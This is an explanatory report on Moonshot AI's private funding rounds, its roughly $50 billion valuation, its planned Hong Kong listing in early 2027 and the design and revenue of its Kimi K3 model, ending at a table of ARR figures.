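# Moonshot AI's $50 billion valuation and its planned Hong Kong listing in early 2027

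## Moonshot AI, and how a Chinese AI company is valued and listed

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi chatbot and the AI models behind it. In early October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had closed a final private funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and was aiming for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. The story, published in Arabic as Al Bayan's *50 مليار دولار تقييم «Moonshot AI» الصينية* (2026), adds that Moonshot was considering raising up to $5 billion. It was also preparing to hold early-look meetings as early as that month, in which a company asks selected investors about demand and price before launching an offering. Bloomberg attributed all of this to unnamed people. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, cautions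 that the timetable and amounts could still change because Chinese agencies have reportedly opened data-security investigations involving the company.

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. Its Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Moonshot released its first Kimi chatbot in October 2023. Its selling point was a long context window, which let it take in about 200,000 Chinese characters at once, the length of a fair-sized book. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts Kimi's audience at more than 20 million monthly users before DeepSeek, a rival laboratory in Hangzhou, began to draw them away. By the end of 2025 the audience had fallen 55%, to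 roughly 9 million.

By then Moonshot had shifted its focus to developers. In July 2025 it released Kimi K2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, subject to a licence) built largely for writing code and carrying out multi-step tasks. Moonshot can still earn money from K2 because the model has about a trillion parameters and few developers own the hardware to run it. Many would rather pay Moonshot to run it for them.

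Investors stayed with the company through the change. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a $500 million round at the end of 2025, including $150 million from IDG Capital and further investment from existing shareholders Alibaba and Tencent. Two other Chinese developers, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, were then about to list in Hong Kong. A second SiliconANGLE (2026) article, from 19 January, reported that Yang insisted Moonshot had no plans for an IPO in the short term. By July 2026, however, the company was asking its shareholders to approve one.

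### What the $50 billion measures

A private company's valuation is calculated from the price investors pay for new shares. Suppose a startup has 800 million shares, and an investor agrees to buy 200 million new ones at $10 each. At that price, the existing shares are worth $8 billion, which is the pre-money valuation. The company receives the investor's $2 billion, which brings the total to $10 billion, the post-money valuation.

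post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new cash = 8 + 2 = $10 billion

investor's stake = new cash ÷ post-money valuation = 2 ÷ 10 = 20%

News reports often give a valuation without saying whether it is pre-money or post-money. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* gives both for Moonshot's previous round, in which the company raised $3.5 billion at $31.5 billion pre-money, or $35 billion post-money. Al Bayan and Kitson each compare the new $50 billion with the $31.5 billion, an increase of 59%. That overstates the gain for investors in the earlier round, because the change in share price is the ratio of the new pre-money valuation to the old post-money one. Neither account labels the $50 billion. If it is pre-money, the share price rose by about 43%. If it already includes the new cash, the rise was smaller.

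A more basic reason to treat such a figure with caution is that most of it is inferred. In the invented example, $2 billion changed hands, and the other $8 billion is inferred from the share price. The investor who paid $10 a share was among the most optimistic about the company, and the price doesn't reflect the views of funds that thought $6 was more accurate and didn't invest. Private investors also tend to buy preferred shares, which pay out before the founders' and employees' ordinary shares if the company fails or is sold at a low price. Some preferred shares also let investors demand their money back if there is no IPO by an agreed date. A headline valuation prices every share as if it had these protections, so it tends to overstate the company's value.

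A listed company's market capitalisation is also its share price times its number of shares, but the price comes from daily trading, in which holders who have lost confidence can sell. This makes it better evidence of what the company is worth, though the advantage is smaller in the first months after an IPO. If Moonshot sold $5 billion of new shares at a pre-money value of $50 billion, the buyers would own 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%, of the company. Sale restrictions would keep most of the other shares off the market, so trading in a small fraction of the shares would again determine the valuation of the whole company.

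Investors usually judge a valuation like this against sales. The reports on Moonshot give its sales as annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is the latest month's subscription and usage revenue multiplied by twelve. Bloomberg's sources put Moonshot's ARR at $300 million in June 2026, which means the company took in about $25 million that month. It would take in $300 million over a year if every month were like June, and the Bloomberg story on ChinaTechNews.com describes ARR as "a gauge of future sales".

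Recognised revenue is the figure in the audited accounts. A company books it as it delivers the service, so a customer who pays $120 on 1 December for a year's subscription adds only $10 to that calendar year's revenue. When a business is growing quickly, its ARR can be much higher than its recognised revenue. If a company earns $10 million in January and its monthly revenue rises by $10 million each month, it earns $120 million in December. Its year-end ARR is 12 times that, or $1.44 billion, while its revenue for the year is $780 million.

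Usage fees are only loosely "recurring" revenue, since a developer who pays per request can switch to another model the next day. Sacra calculates that the $50 billion valuation is roughly 50 times Moonshot's annualised revenue in August. The multiple would be far higher if it were based on the revenue Moonshot had recognised over the preceding twelve months.

### Offshore parents, H shares and the STAR Market

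Where a Chinese company can list, and under what conditions, depends partly on where its parent company is incorporated. Four terms come up often.

In a red-chip structure, a holding company registered abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, holds a business in mainland China, and foreign funds invest in the holding company. Moonshot was dismantling its red-chip structure in the summer of 2026 to clear the way for its listing, Quartz (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg.

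A variable interest entity (VIE) is a Chinese operating company that an offshore parent controls by contract, without owning its shares. Founders use the arrangement in industries where Chinese law restricts foreign ownership. Its weakness is that the parent's claim on the business depends entirely on the contracts.

H shares are Hong Kong-traded shares of companies incorporated in mainland China. A company that has no offshore parent, or has given one up, usually lists in Hong Kong this way.

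The STAR Market, which Fortune (2026) likens to Nasdaq, is the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies. DeepSeek aims to list there, possibly as early as the second quarter of 2027.

### Chapter 18C

To list in Hong Kong by the ordinary route, under Chapter 8 of the exchange's listing rules, a company needs profits or substantial sales. According to JD Supra's *Hong Kong Stock Exchange Welcomes Specialist Tech Companies Under New Chapter 18C*, the profit test requires at least HK$35 million (about $4.5 million) in the latest year and HK$45 million over the two years before. A company without profits can qualify with a market value of HK$4 billion and revenue of HK$500 million. Many young technology companies could meet neither test, and on 31 March 2023 the exchange added a route for them.

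This route, Chapter 18C, is open to companies in five industries. *Listing of Specialist Technology Companies*, a page from HKEX, which runs the exchange, lists them as next-generation information technology, advanced hardware and software, advanced materials, new energy and environmental protection, and new food and agriculture technologies. AI developers come under the first. A company outside the five can still apply if it first persuades the exchange, in a confidential enquiry, that it has the right attributes.

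The chapter then sorts applicants by revenue. A "commercial company" must have earned at least HK$250 million (about $32 million) from its technology in the latest audited year. It must also have spent at least 15% of its operating expenditure over the previous three financial years on research and development, according to PwC (2023). A "pre-commercial company" has no minimum revenue, but its minimum research share is higher, between 30% and 50% depending on its revenue. The minimum market value was originally HK$6 billion for commercial companies and HK$10 billion for pre-commercial ones. The exchange has since lowered these to HK$4 billion and HK$8 billion for applications that arrive by 31 August 2027, according to Cooley (2024). Moonshot's $50 billion valuation, about HK$390 billion, is far above either minimum.

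Until July 2026, a company that could pass the ordinary listing tests had to use the ordinary route rather than the specialist one, Chapter 18C. Many respondents to an exchange consultation thought this perverse, because it excluded companies for having succeeded. In HKEX's *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (2026), the exchange agreed to let such companies choose Chapter 18C. They need neither the investment from sophisticated independent investors that the chapter otherwise requires nor the printed warning at the front of the prospectus. Several respondents doubted that the change was worthwhile, because other parts of the same reform offered most of the benefits to all companies. One of those parts lets a company worth at least HK$40 billion at listing issue special shares with up to twenty votes each, up from ten, which matters particularly to founders. Moonshot's application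 is not public, so outsiders don't know which route it took or what voting rights it requested.

### The steps of a Hong Kong listing

A listing formally begins when the company's sponsors, the investment banks that vouch for it, submit an A1 application and a nearly complete draft prospectus to the exchange. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026), dated 3 September, reports that Moonshot applied that week. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* credits the Chinese outlet LatePost with the news.

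Most applicants could not have filed confidentially two years earlier. An applicant normally had to put its draft on the exchange's website when it applied, and the main exception, as KPMG (2025) describes it, was for companies seeking a secondary listing in Hong Kong. The exchange extended the option to specialist technology and biotech companies in May 2025 and to every new applicant in July 2026. Of the respondents to its consultation, 88% were in favour. Some of the others argued that investors and analysts would have less time to examine a company, and that the prospect of early publication had kept applicants honest in their first drafts. HKEX replied that these drafts change a lot during review and that the later, vetted document is a sounder basis for research. HKEX may well be right, but while Moonshot keeps its draft private, outsiders have no prospectus to check the figures that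 unnamed people give to reporters against.

The July reform also removed a penalty for leaks. Under the earlier guidance, an applicant had to keep its filing secret, and if the filing leaked, the exchange could make it publish the draft. The exchange no longer has that power, so it cannot make Moonshot publish a draft because of LatePost's story.

Under HKEX's *The Exchange to Extend Validity Period of New Listing Applications* (2026), a listing application now stays valid for twelve months, up from six. With the old limit, an application filed in early September 2026 would have lapsed in early March 2027, during the quarter in which Moonshot hopes to list. The extension applies only if the exchange has not suspended its vetting and the company has resolved any major concerns that the exchange or the Securities and Futures Commission, Hong Kong's market regulator, has raised in writing.

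A mainland company must also file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) in Beijing within three working days of applying in Hong Kong. It needs the CSRC's notice that the filing is complete before it can go much further. Meanwhile, the exchange and the Securities and Futures Commission send the company questions about the draft. Once the company has answered them, the exchange's Listing Committee holds a hearing to decide whether the listing may proceed.

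A company that filed confidentially does not have to publish anything until after the hearing. It must then release a post-hearing information pack, a near-final prospectus that includes its financial record. The pack must be out by the time the company gives a draft prospectus to professional investors or begins bookbuilding, when its banks collect orders, whichever comes first. The exchange declined to set a minimum number of days between the pack and the public offer, so the public may have little time to read it.

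Early-look meetings take place earlier, while the regulators are still reviewing the draft. A company has to be careful in them because it may not release publicity material in Hong Kong that the exchange has not cleared. If it does, the exchange can suspend its review and delay the timetable. Respondents who had been through confidential filings described to HKEX the work of negotiating a non-disclosure agreement with each investor. A company that prefers to talk to a wider group can now publish its latest draft early.

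During bookbuilding, the banks present the company to funds and note how many shares each would buy and at what price. Some large buyers, called cornerstone investors, commit in advance to invest a fixed sum in return for a guaranteed allocation of shares. The company publishes its final prospectus, takes orders from the general public for a few days and agrees the offer price with its banks. Trading starts shortly afterwards, giving the company a market capitalisation from the first day.

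The last step is the end of the lock-up, during which existing shareholders may not sell. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the lock-up for a commercial company under Chapter 18C lasts twelve months for controlling shareholders and key staff, six months for the larger specialist investors who came in early, and generally at least six months for cornerstone investors. For a pre-commercial company, the first two periods are twice as long. A company that could have used the ordinary route is exempt from the rule on early investors. The exemption would do little for Moonshot's backers if it lists as a mainland company, because Chinese company law bars shareholders from selling pre-offering shares during the first year of trading. If Moonshot listed that way in March 2027, cornerstone investors could start to sell in September, but the founders and venture funds, whose holdings are far larger,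 could not sell until March 2028 at the earliest.

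## Moonshot's funding rounds and its Hong Kong listing plan

The venture funds that might have to hold their shares until 2028 bought them at very different prices. Investors valued Moonshot at about $4.3 billion in December 2025. The last private round, which closed by early October 2026, valued it at about $50 billion, more than eleven times as much. Yang described the December round in a letter to staff. Most public information about the later rounds comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts differ even on how many rounds there were.

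### From $4.3 billion to $20 billion

Moonshot's first investors put in nearly 2 billion yuan (about $280 million) within two months of its founding in 2023, according to *月之暗面已完成IPO前最后一轮融资，正推进明年第一季度赴港上市* (2026), an article by 红星资本局, the financial desk of a Chengdu newspaper.

In his letter of 31 December 2025, Yang wrote that Moonshot had raised $500 million in its Series C round and that investors had wanted considerably more than it was offering. The company then held over 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) in cash, as Caixin reported in *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026). KrASIA reported the $4.3 billion valuation.

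Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong the following month, and both stocks rose sharply. By 19 January, unnamed sources had told CNBC of a new Moonshot round at a $4.8 billion valuation and said more rounds could follow within weeks, SiliconANGLE reported. GMT8 Press' *Alibaba-Backed Moonshot AI Sees Valuation Jump After Hong Kong IPO Boom* links the higher valuation to the two listings. This is plausible because the market then valued MiniMax at about $15.2 billion, so an investor could easily have thought $4.8 billion cheap for a comparable developer.

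Moonshot's valuation had more than doubled again by 17 February, when CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026) appeared. Moonshot planned to spend most of the new money on computing power and on training its next model, K3. The only funding total for January and February, $1.9 billion, comes from Machine Herald's *Moonshot AI Closes $2 Billion Round at $20 Billion Valuation* (2026), which credits TechNode. This figure is less reliable than the others because an AI model writes Machine Herald's articles.

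The evidence for the next round is stronger. Bloomberg's *China's Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026), dated 8 June, cites unnamed people who put Moonshot's post-money value, which includes the new investment, at $20 billion. The food-delivery company Meituan led the round, through its investment arm Long-Z according to Machine Herald. The other backers included the state-owned operator China Mobile and the private equity firm CPE, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Most accounts date the round to May, but Bloomberg's sources said in June that it was still about to close. The new investors paid about $2 billion for about 10% of the company, which was valued at $18 billion before their investment.

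### The July round

Bloomberg reported in June that Moonshot was already in early talks about another round, seeking as much as $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. In July it raised $3.5 billion at a pre-money valuation of $31.5 billion, according to KrASIA, which credited Bloomberg.

post-money valuation = 31.5 + 3.5 = $35 billion

new investors' stake = 3.5 ÷ 35 = 10%

If Moonshot issued no other shares in between, its share price rose 57.5% in the roughly two months after the Meituan round (31.5 ÷ 20 = 1.575).

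Each round also reduced the percentage stake of every shareholder who did not buy new shares. A fund that owned 1% of Moonshot before the Meituan round and bought no more would have owned 0.9% after it and 0.81% after the July round. The value of its holding would still have grown from $180 million to about $284 million.

Sources disagree on the number of rounds, probably partly because a round's pre-money and post-money valuations have been counted as separate rounds. 红星资本局 counts six in 2026 by the end of July: three in January and February that took the valuation from $10 billion to $18 billion, then one at $20 billion in May, one at $31.5 billion in June and one at $35 billion in July. Bloomberg called the financing that began in June the third in six months. By KrASIA's figures, $31.5 billion and $35 billion are the pre-money and post-money valuations of a single round. The $18 billion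 figure also matches the pre-money valuation of the Meituan round, so 红星资本局 may have counted that round twice.

China's National AI Industry Investment Fund was reportedly among the lead investors in the July round. According to KrASIA, Moonshot's other shareholders include the companies Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, China Mobile, Andon Health and 37 Interactive Entertainment; and the venture firms HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China), IDG Capital, Capital Today, 5Y Capital, Gaorong Ventures and YF Capital.

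*消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Moonshot was bringing in several state-linked investors in the hope of winning regulators' approval for its listing. If that is right, the July price is harder to interpret, because a state fund may invest for reasons of industrial policy, and a company that wants a particular shareholder has reason to accept a lower price.

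### The $50 billion round

By 22 July Moonshot was planning to open talks in August for one more private round and seek a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*, translated from the Chinese outlet IPO Zaozhidao, also gives $50 billion as the pre-money valuation. Moonshot had told investors who confirmed their interest that the round would close on 27 August.

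The round closed later than that. On 3 September, two people told Reuters that it was still in progress, in a story DealStreetAsia published as *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Bloomberg's sources described it as complete on 6 October.

Neither the Reuters story nor the accounts of Bloomberg's October story specify whether the $50 billion valuation is pre-money or post-money. It is most likely pre-money, because Moonshot offered the round on that basis and the number did not change. The post-money valuation would then be higher by the amount raised, which nobody has reported. TechNode described the amount as undisclosed in August, and the October accounts do not give it either. If Moonshot raised $3.5 billion again, a pre-money valuation of $50 billion would mean that the company was worth $53.5 billion after the round and that its share price had risen by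 43% since July. If the $50 billion already included the new cash, the company was worth $46.5 billion before the round and its share price had risen by 33%.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion, basis not given | – (IDG Capital put in $150 million) | Caixin, KrASIA; SiliconANGLE for IDG Capital |
| January 2026 | $1.9 billion together with February | $4.8 billion, basis not given | – | SiliconANGLE, citing CNBC; Machine Herald for the amount |
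| February 2026 | See January | Above $10 billion, basis not given | – | CnTechPost |
| May 2026, closing in June | About $2 billion | $20 billion post-money | Meituan, through Long-Z | Bloomberg; Machine Herald for Long-Z |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $31.5 billion pre-money, $35 billion post-money | National AI Industry Investment Fund, among others | KrASIA, citing Bloomberg |
| September or early October 2026 | Undisclosed | About $50 billion, probably pre-money | – | Al Bayan, from Bloomberg; DealStreetAsia, from Reuters |

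On these figures, investors put in about $7.4 billion from January to July. The valuation grew by about $46 billion between December and the last round, and the new money accounts for roughly a sixth of that. The rest came from investors agreeing to pay more for each share.

### The listing plan

Yang had also written in his December letter that Moonshot was in no rush to go public, but less than three months later the company was considering a listing. China Daily's *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish* (2026), an agency story from 26 March, reports that talks with two banks were at an early stage and that no date had been set. In May Moonshot reportedly told its shareholders that it had begun to take apart its offshore structure.

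In July, Moonshot sent its investors a shareholder resolution asking them to approve a Hong Kong IPO. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the listing could happen within six months, or by mid-January 2027. According to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*, the company had been preparing to go ahead before it released Kimi K3 that month, and it judged the time right once its ARR reached $300 million. K3's success therefore did not prompt the listing, though it may have raised the price investors would pay.

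IFR, a Reuters publication that covers capital markets, reported that Moonshot could apply to the exchange as early as August and raise about $3 billion. On 3 August, 李 (2026), in *月之暗面最早于本月提交香港IPO申请？*, quoted a person familiar with the matter who called this untrue, but got no reply from the company. 香港商報's *月之暗面否認本月內提交香港IPO申請* (2026) and KrASIA attribute the denial to Moonshot itself. Moonshot reportedly applied in the first days of September, so the denial was accurate about August, though IFR was wrong by only a few days.

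Meanwhile, investors were hearing a more detailed timetable. In IPO Zaozhidao's version, Moonshot would apply by 30 September and list at the end of 2026 or in the first quarter of 2027. According to 杨, two people told the Financial Times that the listing might have to wait until 2027, while a third thought it could come sooner if the company resolved its regulatory problems.

KrASIA reported that some institutions in the last private round considered the first quarter a relatively good time to list, within a window from the end of 2026 to the second quarter of 2027. But Zhipu's lock-up ends in January, and if its early shareholders sell heavily, investors could pay less for similar companies just as Moonshot is setting the price of its own shares. Investors might also lose interest in AI listings if many more companies list and their sales do not keep up with their valuations.

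LatePost reported the confidential A1 application on 2 September. Three people confirmed it to Reuters, and IFR's sources expected trading to start in the fourth quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI to go public in Hong Kong as early as Q4*. A week later, Moonshot was reportedly considering a second listing in Shanghai. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributes the idea to Moonshot's need for cash and the many companies already waiting to list in Hong Kong.

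Several sources had thought in the summer that Moonshot could list before the end of 2026, but Bloomberg's story of 6 October narrowed the target to the first quarter of 2027. Its sources said discussions were continuing and the timing could change. 凤凰网's *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026), a Chinese account of the story, notes that Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment because of the National Day holiday.

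### How much Moonshot would sell, and through which banks

IFR's sources put the offering at about $3 billion, as did one of the people who spoke to Reuters. A day later, on 4 September, 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026) gave a figure of "up to" $5 billion, which Bloomberg repeated in October. The $3 billion may therefore be the expected amount and the $5 billion a maximum. Moonshot is unlikely to have raised its target in the single day between the two figures.

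If Moonshot sells only new shares and the IPO values it at $50 billion before the new cash, IPO buyers would own 5.7% of the company after a $3 billion offering (3 ÷ 53), or about 9% after a $5 billion offering. If the $50 billion included the new cash, those stakes would be 6% and 10%. The IPO could be priced differently from the private round. At a pre-money value of $35 billion, the company's valuation after the July round, buyers in a $5 billion offering would own 12.5%.

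Either amount would be far more than its rivals raised in January, when MiniMax took in $619 million and Zhipu $560 million. But $3 billion is less than Moonshot raised privately in July. After a listing, its investors could eventually sell their shares on the exchange, which KrASIA describes as a key expectation of those who joined the last round.

The two banks in the March talks were China International Capital Corporation (CICC), a Beijing investment bank, and Goldman Sachs. 金融界 reported that by September Deutsche Bank had joined them and Moonshot had appointed Bank of America as overall coordinator. In a Hong Kong IPO, the overall coordinator manages the sale of shares to institutions and advises the company on the price and who gets the shares. Sponsors have a separate role, although the same bank can do both. None of these accounts identifies Moonshot's sponsors.

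### How far to trust the reports

Moonshot has said very little in public, apart from the reported denial in August. Its most detailed statement about funding is Yang's letter, an internal document that reached the press. The company had not publicly confirmed the $50 billion round when TechNode wrote about it in August. Asked about the listing in September, it said it had no comment and currently had no information to disclose, The Standard reported. It did not answer Bloomberg in October.

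China's company registry shows that Moonshot's mainland company changed from a limited liability company into a joint-stock company on 29 July. A mainland company must take this form before it can sell shares to the public. The change fits a planned listing, but a company can convert long before it lists. The entry does not show what investors paid or whether Moonshot has applied to the exchange. KrASIA adds that the records available in August did not confirm that the company had finished restructuring, and that some entries appear late.

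Everything else comes from unnamed sources. The A1 application is the best supported claim, because LatePost, Reuters and IFR all reported it within two days. Reuters, IPO Zaozhidao and Bloomberg each had sources for a valuation of about $50 billion. The news that the round had closed and the narrower first-quarter target came only from Bloomberg. Al Bayan and 凤凰网 both retell Bloomberg's story, so they don't independently confirm it.

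People who know the terms of a private deal usually work for the company, its banks or its investors, all of which gain if the market comes to see $50 billion as the normal price. One of TechNode's sources, for example, said that investor interest had intensified after K3 and that institutions were registering the amounts they intended to invest, though such indications don't bind an investor until it signs.

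Leaks about Moonshot's valuation have been fairly accurate. The $30 billion valuation that Bloomberg reported in June became $31.5 billion, and the $50 billion target reported in July had not changed by October. Leaked dates and fundraising amounts have been less reliable. Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July after seeking no more than $2 billion, the last private round missed its August closing date, and the listing it hoped for in 2026 slipped to 2027.

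The prospectus should settle most of the open questions about Moonshot's funding. Hong Kong's exchange requires applicants to disclose what pre-IPO investors paid for their shares, including the price per share and its discount to the offer price. These disclosures would show how much Moonshot raised in its last private round and whether the $50 billion valuation included that money.

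## Kimi K3 and the revenue behind the valuation

Moonshot's plan to seek $50 billion became known on 22 July, less than a week after it launched Kimi K3, the model that now drives its sales. K3 writes code, carries out office and research tasks, and reads images as well as text. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and no open-weight model was larger when it came out. It can take in about a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, reports that the model still trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

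A model this large is expensive to run, which reduces Moonshot's profits. Much of K3's design is meant to lower that cost.

### How K3's design affects its cost

In a simple language model, every parameter is used to process every token, so a model ten times larger needs about ten times as much computation. K3 avoids this with a mixture-of-experts design. It has 93 layers, nearly all of which contain 896 sub-networks called experts. In each of these layers, a router scores the experts for each token, and only the 16 with the highest scores process it, along with two shared experts that process every token. As a result, K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, or about 3.7% of the total, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the specification sheet posted with the weights.

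This saves computation but not memory. The next token may go to different experts, so the operator has to keep all 2.8 trillion parameters loaded. K3 is also no cheaper to run than its predecessor, K2. K2 used 32.6 billion parameters per token, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report. K3 therefore does roughly three times as much computation per token.

K3 also reduces the amount of data each expert handles. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that a conventional design sends each chosen expert the full list of numbers that represents a token. K3 first compresses that list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, which roughly halves the traffic between the many chips that hold the experts. During training, Moonshot also kept adjusting the experts' scores so that each received a similar share of the tokens. If the router had favoured a few experts, the chips holding them would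 have fallen behind while the others sat idle.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) is designed to reduce the memory and computation that long inputs require. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. In standard attention, a layer stores a record of every earlier token and searches all of them for each new one. Halfway through a million-token input, it is searching 500,000 records, so the memory and the computation per token both grow with the length of the text.

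A KDA layer instead keeps a fixed-size table of numbers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model that uses KDA, describes how the table works. For each new token, the layer looks up the value already stored under that token's key and adds some or all of the difference between that value and the new one. If the stored value is 40 and the new value is 50, the layer adds up to 10 to the existing entry rather than creating a second one. Old information fades at a separate rate for each row, so the layer can keep some things much longer than others.

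A fixed-size table cannot hold every detail of a million tokens, so K3 uses KDA in 69 of its 93 layers and full attention over the text in the other 24. Only those 24 layers need memory that grows with the input. On very long texts, K3 needs about a quarter of the memory for earlier tokens that it would need if every layer used full attention.

Some outside evidence suggests that KDA also improves accuracy. The AliceAI developers used it to replace Gated DeltaNet, a similar method with a fixed memory, in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Mathematics scores rose by about 2 to 6 percentage points. This does not show that KDA beats full attention, and K3 is far larger than the models they tested.

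Attention Residuals change how information passes from one layer to the next. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, and later layers receive only that total, so a useful result from layer 5 is hard to pick out at layer 80. With Attention Residuals, each layer assigns its own weights to the earlier results and draws mainly on the ones it needs. Storing every layer's output would take a lot of memory, so K3 groups the layers into eight blocks of up to twelve, adds up the outputs within each block, and applies the weights to those sums. Attention Residuals are the only part of the design that raises costs. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that they add about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of running the model, in return for a small but consistent gain in quality.

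Moonshot estimates that these changes, together with better training data and methods, make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2, meaning that K2's methods would need about 2.5 times as much training computation to reach the same result. The estimate applies to training, so it is of little use for judging what Moonshot spends on serving customers.

Moonshot further reduced the computation needed to process long inputs in K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November. Raschka explains that in the 24 layers that used to search the whole text, the model now selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens at each step. Near the end of a million-token input, that is about one token in 500. The change saves computation but not memory, because all the earlier tokens must stay available for selection.

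### How Moonshot earns money from a free download

K3, like K2, is too large for most customers to run themselves. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) puts the size of its files at 1.56 terabytes. Holding them would take sixteen chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, which would leave almost no memory to process customers' text. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends connecting 64 or more AI chips.

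Moonshot sells subscriptions to its Kimi apps and its coding tool, and also sells an enterprise version. Its engineers help companies such as AsiaInfo Technologies and Kingsoft Cloud deploy its models, according to Sacra. But most of its revenue comes from its application programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to models on Moonshot's servers. *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026) reports that the API accounted for more than 70% of revenue in June and that its share was rising. In a speech around that time, the head of Moonshot's enterprise business said API revenue and the number of paying users abroad had each grown 400%. The article does not give the period for this growth, so the figure is hard to interpret.

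For K3, Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. Input that its servers have already processed costs only $0.30. This discount matters a great deal in programming, where an AI agent may send the same files and conversation again with every request. The servers can keep the results of their earlier work and reuse them, a technique known as caching. Moonshot puts the share of input that comes from the cache in coding work at more than 90%. At exactly 90%:

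average input price = 0.9 × $0.30 + 0.1 × $3.00 = $0.57 per million tokens

A request with 100,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output would then cost about 9 cents, compared with 33 cents without the cache.

Token prices alone can be misleading, because one model may need many more tokens than another to finish the same job. Moonshot's report also compares the cost per task. According to arxiviq's summary of the results, K3 cost $2.03 per task on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. That was half the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol, and K3 scored slightly higher.

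Other companies can also download K3 and sell access to it, possibly for less than Moonshot charges. K2's licence allowed them to do this with the earlier model without paying Moonshot. It only required products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently.

K3's licence is much more restrictive. According to Sacra, a company that sells access to AI models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. The requirement does not cover companies that run K3 for internal use or build it into a particular feature of a product. For example, a maker of accounting software could use K3 to sort invoices without an agreement, but a large cloud company would need one to offer its customers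 general access to the model.

The largest potential licensees are American. On 26 August, Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot was asking the three companies for up to 30% of what they earned from K3 on their clouds. Three people familiar with the talks said they were early and might come to nothing. One said the two sides still had to settle the split, access to data, and how Moonshot could audit customers' token use. Without an audit, Moonshot would have to trust each cloud company's own count of what it owed.

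No agreement with any of the three appears to have become public by early December, and Sacra treats the 30% as a negotiating position. Moonshot has signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, Reuters' sources said, and the Chinese IT services company Chinasoft International announced one in July without disclosing the split. Alibaba is also reportedly seeking such agreements for its own open model.

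If the three American clouds sold $1 billion of K3 services in a year, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $300 million, as much as its ARR in June, and it would not have to supply any chips. Some of those customers, though, would otherwise have paid Moonshot directly. When a customer who spends $100 on Moonshot's API moves to Amazon, Moonshot's revenue from that customer falls to $30, but it no longer pays for the computing. It comes out ahead only if serving that customer had cost more than $70. Moonshot has not published its computing costs, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cloud deals would raise its profits or just replace some of its sales.

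### From $100 million to $1 billion

Moonshot's ARR passed $100 million in early March, according to LatePost. *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* cites a Bloomberg report that it reached $200 million in April, while *ARR破3亿美元，月之暗面估值增至315亿美元*, which relays Shanghai Securities News, puts that milestone in May. Both articles give $300 million for June. A person at an institution close to Moonshot told Shanghai Securities News that the company gave investors the $300 million figure during its funding talks.

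The August figure also came from the company. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Moonshot had recently told investors its ARR passed $1 billion that month and that it was aiming for $2 billion by the end of the year. PostToday's *จีนผงาด! Moonshot AI ตั้งเป้าโกยรายได้ 2 พันล้านเหรียญภายในสิ้นปี* (2026) also reports the target, but from the same Bloomberg story. The company's figure is better evidence than an analyst's estimate because Moonshot knows what it sold, but it was also trying to persuade the same investors to accept a $50 billion valuation.

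| Date | ARR | Revenue in that month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | $100 million | About $8 million | LatePost |
| April 2026 | $200 million | About $17 million | Bloomberg (TMTPost gives May) |
| June 2026 | $300 million | $25 million | 李, TMTPost, Bloomberg |
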